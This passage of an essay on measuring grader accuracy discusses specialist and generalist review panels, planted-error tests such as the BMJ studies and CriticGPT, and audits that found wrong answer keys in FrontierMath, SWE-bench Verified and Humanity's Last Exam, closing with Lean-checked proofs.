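One specialist who spots the flaw 70% of the time and wrongly objects to 10% of sound proofs easily beats the majority vote. She also catches more flaws than the rule that requires two objections, and wrongly flags fewer sound proofs. Only the rule of flagging every proof with at least one objection catches more flaws than she does, and most of its flags are false.

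If 20 out of 100 proofs are flawed, a panel using the single-objection rule flags about 17 of them, along with 49 of the 80 sound proofs. Only about a quarter of the flagged proofs are flawed, and rejecting them all would discard more than half of the sound ones. Someone therefore has to decide which flags are correct. Another vote among the generalists won't work, because most of them have already looked at the flaw and missed it.

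A specialist can settle the flags fairly quickly if each objection names the faulty step. The nine generalists would raise about 36 true objections and 72 false ones across the 100 proofs. At half an hour each, checking them would take the specialist 54 hours, compared with 500 hours to read all the proofs at five hours each. She may also catch more flaws this way. If she recognizes a real flaw 95% of the time once somebody has pointed to it, she and the panel together catch 0.87 × 0.95, or about 82%, compared with 70% when she reads alone.

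This arrangement saves only the specialist's time. The generalists still read every proof, 900 readings in all, so it makes sense when specialists are very scarce and generalists are cheap to hire. With enough specialists, an organiser would do better to have two or three of them read everything and then discuss what they found.

The 87% also holds only if all flaws are equally easy to see, and the BMJ results suggest they aren't. If half of the flaws are familiar ones that each generalist spots 35% of the time, and half are unfamiliar ones that each spots 5% of the time, the average detection rate is still 20%. But the panel flags 98% of the familiar flaws and only 37% of the unfamiliar ones, or 67% overall, slightly fewer than the specialist catches alone. Adding more generalists would mostly produce more objections to the familiar flaws and more false alarms.

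### How planted errors create an accuracy record

A panel that plants errors knows right away which reviewers caught them, whereas ACE's organisers had to wait for questions to resolve before they could score forecasters. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests using test manuscripts in this way to measure how accurately reviewers identify problems.

The BMJ results allow a rough estimate of how much such a test reveals about a reviewer. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation of the scores on the first paper as 1.9 errors, around the average of 2.58 out of nine. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and all the errors equally hard, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.4. A standard formula from testing theory (Kuder and Richardson's formula 21) turns this excess into an estimate of the test's reliability:

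reliability = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M × (k − M) / (k × S²))

Here k is the number of errors (9), M the average score (2.58) and S the standard deviation (1.9), which gives a reliability of about 0.55. ACE forecasters needed a season of about 130 questions to reach a reliability between 0.38 and 0.65. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a second paper with nine errors would raise the 0.55 to about 0.71.

That is probably too optimistic, because all nine errors were in the same paper. A reviewer who was in a hurry, or who stopped after finding three fatal flaws, would get a low score that is weak evidence of their ability. Still, a panel could learn more about its graders from two or three test papers than tournament organizers learn about forecasters from dozens of questions.

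Planting many errors in each paper makes the test less realistic. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the BMJ wouldn't normally send reviewers papers as bad as these. Some reviewers searched for the studies online and discovered that they were altered versions of published articles. Some of those reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realized that the errors were deliberate and looked harder. Planting a single error in each paper would be more realistic but much slower. By the formula used for GDPval's graders, each grader needs to see about 90 errors to distinguish one who catches 30% from one who catches 50%, which means ten papers with nine errors each or 90 papers with one each. A reasonable compromise is to plant several errors in each item and ask graders to list every problem they find, even if they have already decided to reject the work.

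The panel also needs items without planted errors. A grader who objects to every step of every proof will catch every planted error and would have scored perfectly on the BMJ's counts of errors found. False objections are hard to count, though, because an unaltered item may have faults of its own. When a grader objects to something nobody planted, a specialist has to decide whether the objection is correct.

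### Errors nobody thought to plant

The most serious limitation is that planted errors test only what their designers thought of. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* put ten errors into each of five manuscripts, following a fixed curriculum in biostatistics and research methods. This suits a course meant to teach trainee doctors that curriculum. A panel that picked its graders by such a test would get people who are good at finding textbook mistakes, but it wouldn't learn how they handle a citation to a theorem that doesn't exist.

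Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones of the same type. Somebody who alters one step of a sound proof usually leaves the rest alone, so a careful reader can notice that the altered step doesn't fit. An AI system that makes a mistake tends to build the rest of its argument on that mistake, so the result can look consistent.

McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. They also trained other models to guess which code contained an inserted bug, and small models struggled to do so. They still consider it a key limitation that inserted bugs are quite different from the errors models make naturally.

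"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested reviewers on both inserted bugs and natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a contractor had caught during ordinary grading. The natural bugs are easier than average, since somebody has already found them. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on natural ones. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, so part of its larger lead there may come from practice on that kind of error. Human reviewers also find the natural bugs easier, which would narrow CriticGPT's lead on them. Graders who regularly take planted-error tests could likewise improve more at finding planted errors than at finding natural ones.

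An organiser can check whether planted errors are a fair way to choose graders by giving the graders both planted and natural errors and ranking them on each. If the two rankings differ, the organiser should rely more on the natural errors to choose graders, and use the planted ones to screen out people who aren't reading.

The difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors matters just as much when a panel uses the planted ones to estimate how many natural ones it has missed. Suppose an organiser plants ten errors in an AI-written report, and the graders catch four of them and six natural ones. If natural errors are as likely to be caught as planted ones, the graders caught about 40% of those too, so the report had about 15 natural errors and about nine remain. If natural errors are only half as likely to be caught, the report had about 30 and about 24 remain.

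## Benchmark answer keys that later proved wrong

Natural errors sometimes come to light when somebody rechecks work that a panel has already approved. This has happened repeatedly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for testing AI systems. A benchmark's answer key contains the answers counted as correct, or the tests that stand in for them, and some expert once accepted each entry. When people re-examine the key a year or two later, they learn which of those verdicts were right, as forecasters do when a question resolves.

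### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its hundreds of unpublished problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large whole number, so a script can check a model's answer against the key. Expert mathematicians checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time, and the reviewers found errors in about one problem in 20.

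In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI thought most of the flags were valid and had people check them. It released a second version a month later, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes. Tier 4 has the hardest problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share changed |
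|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

In 2024, the second reviewers had found errors in 5% of problems. If the true rate was already 42%, they caught about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have counted smaller errors in 2026, but the gap is so large that the second reviewers must have missed many errors. They probably read the author's solutions and made the same mistakes, since solving a problem from scratch could have taken days.

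### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the system receives a bug report and the code, and writes a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies a set of tests, including the ones that accompanied the original human fix. Some of these tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers independently reviewing each. The 500 tasks that passed this review became SWE-bench Verified.

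Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

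- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a good fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description left out. One human fix had solved three separate bugs. The task described one of them and tested for all three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

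The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty according to the audit. OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks. If 5% of those are faulty too, the rate for the whole benchmark is about 20%.

The three original reviewers had a hard job, because to notice that a test is too strict, an engineer has to imagine correct fixes that differ from the one shown. The later engineers probably knew that a strong model kept failing these tasks, which would have prompted them to look for such fixes. That knowledge may also have made them too ready to blame the tests, though the second team's recheck guards against that.

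### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 academic questions by nearly 1,000 contributors. They admitted a question only if leading AI models got it wrong. The two organisations and the exam's contributors (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then refined these questions and selected among them, but the organisers did not expect the reviewers to verify the full solutions.

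A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to stump models, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys and nearly all of these passed the filter, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 that passed, or 27%. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were presumably reworded versions of the same question, but it shows how the filter could raise a modest error rate about fivefold.

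In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam after its researchers found some of them puzzling. Its AI agent searched the published literature, and independent specialists took part. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

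The benchmark's creators responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%. If they had counted every question that any expert objected to, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. So further discussion cleared about a quarter of the challenged questions. In some cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, missed by the others, that confirmed the answer. Some questions also rest on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search can't confirm.

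Both sides' methods have a weakness. A published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. The creators had an interest in a low figure. In their audits before release, students from top US universities fully solved samples of 200 questions, and each objection passed between the organisers, the question's author and the auditors until they reached consensus. An author who argues well can win such a discussion while being wrong. These audits led to an estimate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

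In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several AI models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed fixes for the repairable questions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain.

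Many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores. Zhai and colleagues don't say how many changed the question or answer, but their results allow an estimate. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points on the whole benchmark and 29.94 points on the questions where the wording or answer had changed. If its score elsewhere stayed the same, those questions make up 7.78 / 29.94, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models listed. Some of these changes only repaired notation, so the share of wrong answers must be lower.

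The gains need some caution because Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose own model is among those tested, and they used models' answers to help find faults. If this use of models' answers moved the new key towards answers that models tend to give, part of the improvement came from the method.

A smaller check supports an error rate in the teens. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The questions were chosen because they had text-only, exact answers and required several steps of reasoning. With a sample this small, the true rate for such questions could be between about 10% and 25%.

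### What happens when people recheck only the failures

The percentages from the three audits aren't comparable, because the auditors chose their items differently.

| Benchmark | Items re-examined | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which a strong model kept failing | 59.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | About 30% |

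Rechecking the questions that models fail is an efficient way to find wrong answer keys, since a wrong key usually makes good answers fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models on statistics exams and rechecked only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. This method would have missed a wrong key if several models had made the same mistake as the key.

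So the method corrects the key errors that lower models' scores and leaves those that raise them. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong keys. A model answers 600 of the other 900 correctly. On the 100 faulty questions, it matches the wrong key 20 times, gives the true answer 60 times and makes a different mistake 20 times.

| Key used for scoring | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Original key | 62% |
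| Key corrected only where the model failed | 68% |
| Fully corrected key | 66% |

The original key understates the model's ability and the partly corrected one overstates it. The partial audit also finds only 80 of the 100 faults.

A model that has seen the answers can match a faulty key without sharing the key writer's misconception. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An audit that starts from one model's failures would skip any faulty task the model had passed from memory.

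Tests that accept wrong fixes are also hard to find by examining failed attempts. OpenAI recommended a replacement called SWE-Bench Pro and later audited it with an automated pipeline that examined models' attempts, task information and records of how the attempts failed. Those records can expose a test that is too strict, but a wrong fix that passes a lenient test leaves no failure to examine.

The remedy is to also recheck some of the items that models passed, and a small sample can be enough. If 60 randomly chosen ones are all sound, the fault rate among passed items is probably below 5%, because at 5% the chance of finding no faults in 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

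### Turning re-examination into accuracy records

Epoch AI, OpenAI and FutureHouse published the share of items that were faulty, but no scores for the people who had approved them. An organiser who kept the right notes could calculate those scores from the audit.

1. Every grader signs each verdict and states the probability that it will survive a careful re-examination. Graders do this before seeing anyone else's verdict.
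2. After grading ends, the organiser draws a random sample of items, ignoring whether the graders agreed and how well models did.
3. People who haven't seen the original verdicts re-examine the sample, with more time than the first graders had.
4. The organiser scores each grader's stated probabilities with the Brier score, as if they were forecasts.

Scoring graders against later corrections to an answer key tests them on mistakes that nobody planted. Their stated probabilities show which of them know when they are guessing. A FrontierMath reviewer who believed the original estimate of one error in 20 might give every problem a 95% chance of being sound. If 42% of her problems later needed changes, her Brier score would be 0.42 × 1.805 + 0.58 × 0.005, or 0.76, which is worse than the 0.5 she would get by answering 50% every time.

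Organisers can still focus on checking suspicious items if they also sample the rest and weight the results. For SWE-bench Verified, that could mean checking all 138 suspicious tasks and a random 36 of the other 362, with each of the 36 representing about ten tasks. If two of the 36 were faulty, they would count as about 20. Adding the 82 faulty tasks among the suspicious ones would give an estimate of 102 for the whole benchmark, or about 20%. The same weights would apply to the scores of the graders who had approved these tasks.

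Random sampling doesn't make up for a weak recheck, though. Epoch AI's second reviews in 2024 used a random sample, yet they suggested an error rate far below the one that emerged in 2026. If Epoch AI had used them to score its first reviewers, most of those who had approved a faulty problem would have been marked correct. The people who re-examine an item need some advantage over those who first approved it, such as an independent answer that conflicts with the key. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or reference answer. A confident answer that contradicts the key is therefore a good reason to look closely, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

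Some items won't resolve however carefully people check them. Zhai and colleagues published labels for the questions that failed their first round of checks. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, they classified more than 95% of the answers as right or wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters stayed uncertain, partly because the team lacked the specialists to settle them. A mathematician could therefore build an accuracy record on questions like these much faster than an engineer.

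As with spot checks, the records would also be too short to rank good graders. Until the same people have worked on several projects, an organiser can learn more by pooling the results, for example to see whether professors' verdicts are upheld more often than doctoral students'. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were also audited only after about a year and a half, by which time many graders will have moved on. Rechecking a sample within weeks would give graders a score while they still remember the items.

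### What a mechanical check settles

All three benchmarks used automatic scoring. A script compared FrontierMath answers with the key, tests checked the code for SWE-bench, and a language model compared answers with the key for Humanity's Last Exam. Automation made the scoring consistent, but people had written the answer keys and tests, so the software applied their mistakes to every model.

Proofs in Lean depend much less on a standard like this, because the software checks the argument itself and there is no stored answer that could be wrong. Epoch AI uses Lean for a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The correct answers were unknown when the benchmark began, so no panel could have written a key. By late October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the problems as solved, counting solutions by both people and AI systems.

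People still have to check the formal statements. A Google project had already translated 50 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. Its staff reviewed the translations but warn that they aren't Lean experts and that errors may exist. Even small errors can matter a great deal. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a statement that fails to exclude zero can be true or false for a reason unrelated to the problem. A proof of that statement would pass the check without solving the original problem.

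This saves graders a lot of work because they check the statements instead of the proofs. A statement may be a few lines long while its proof runs to many pages, and once specialists have approved the statement, the software can check any number of attempted proofs. A panel that could assign only two or three readers to each proof might be able to assign ten to each statement.

Panels can also use formal proofs to score graders who have already judged a written proof. If someone later completes a Lean version that follows the same argument, the referees who accepted the written proof were right. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the proof may be wrong or the translation may be too much work. Scoring graders only on proofs that were easy to formalize would bias the results, as rechecking only the failures does, but this time in the graders' favour, since clear and conventional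 proofs are probably also the easiest to judge.
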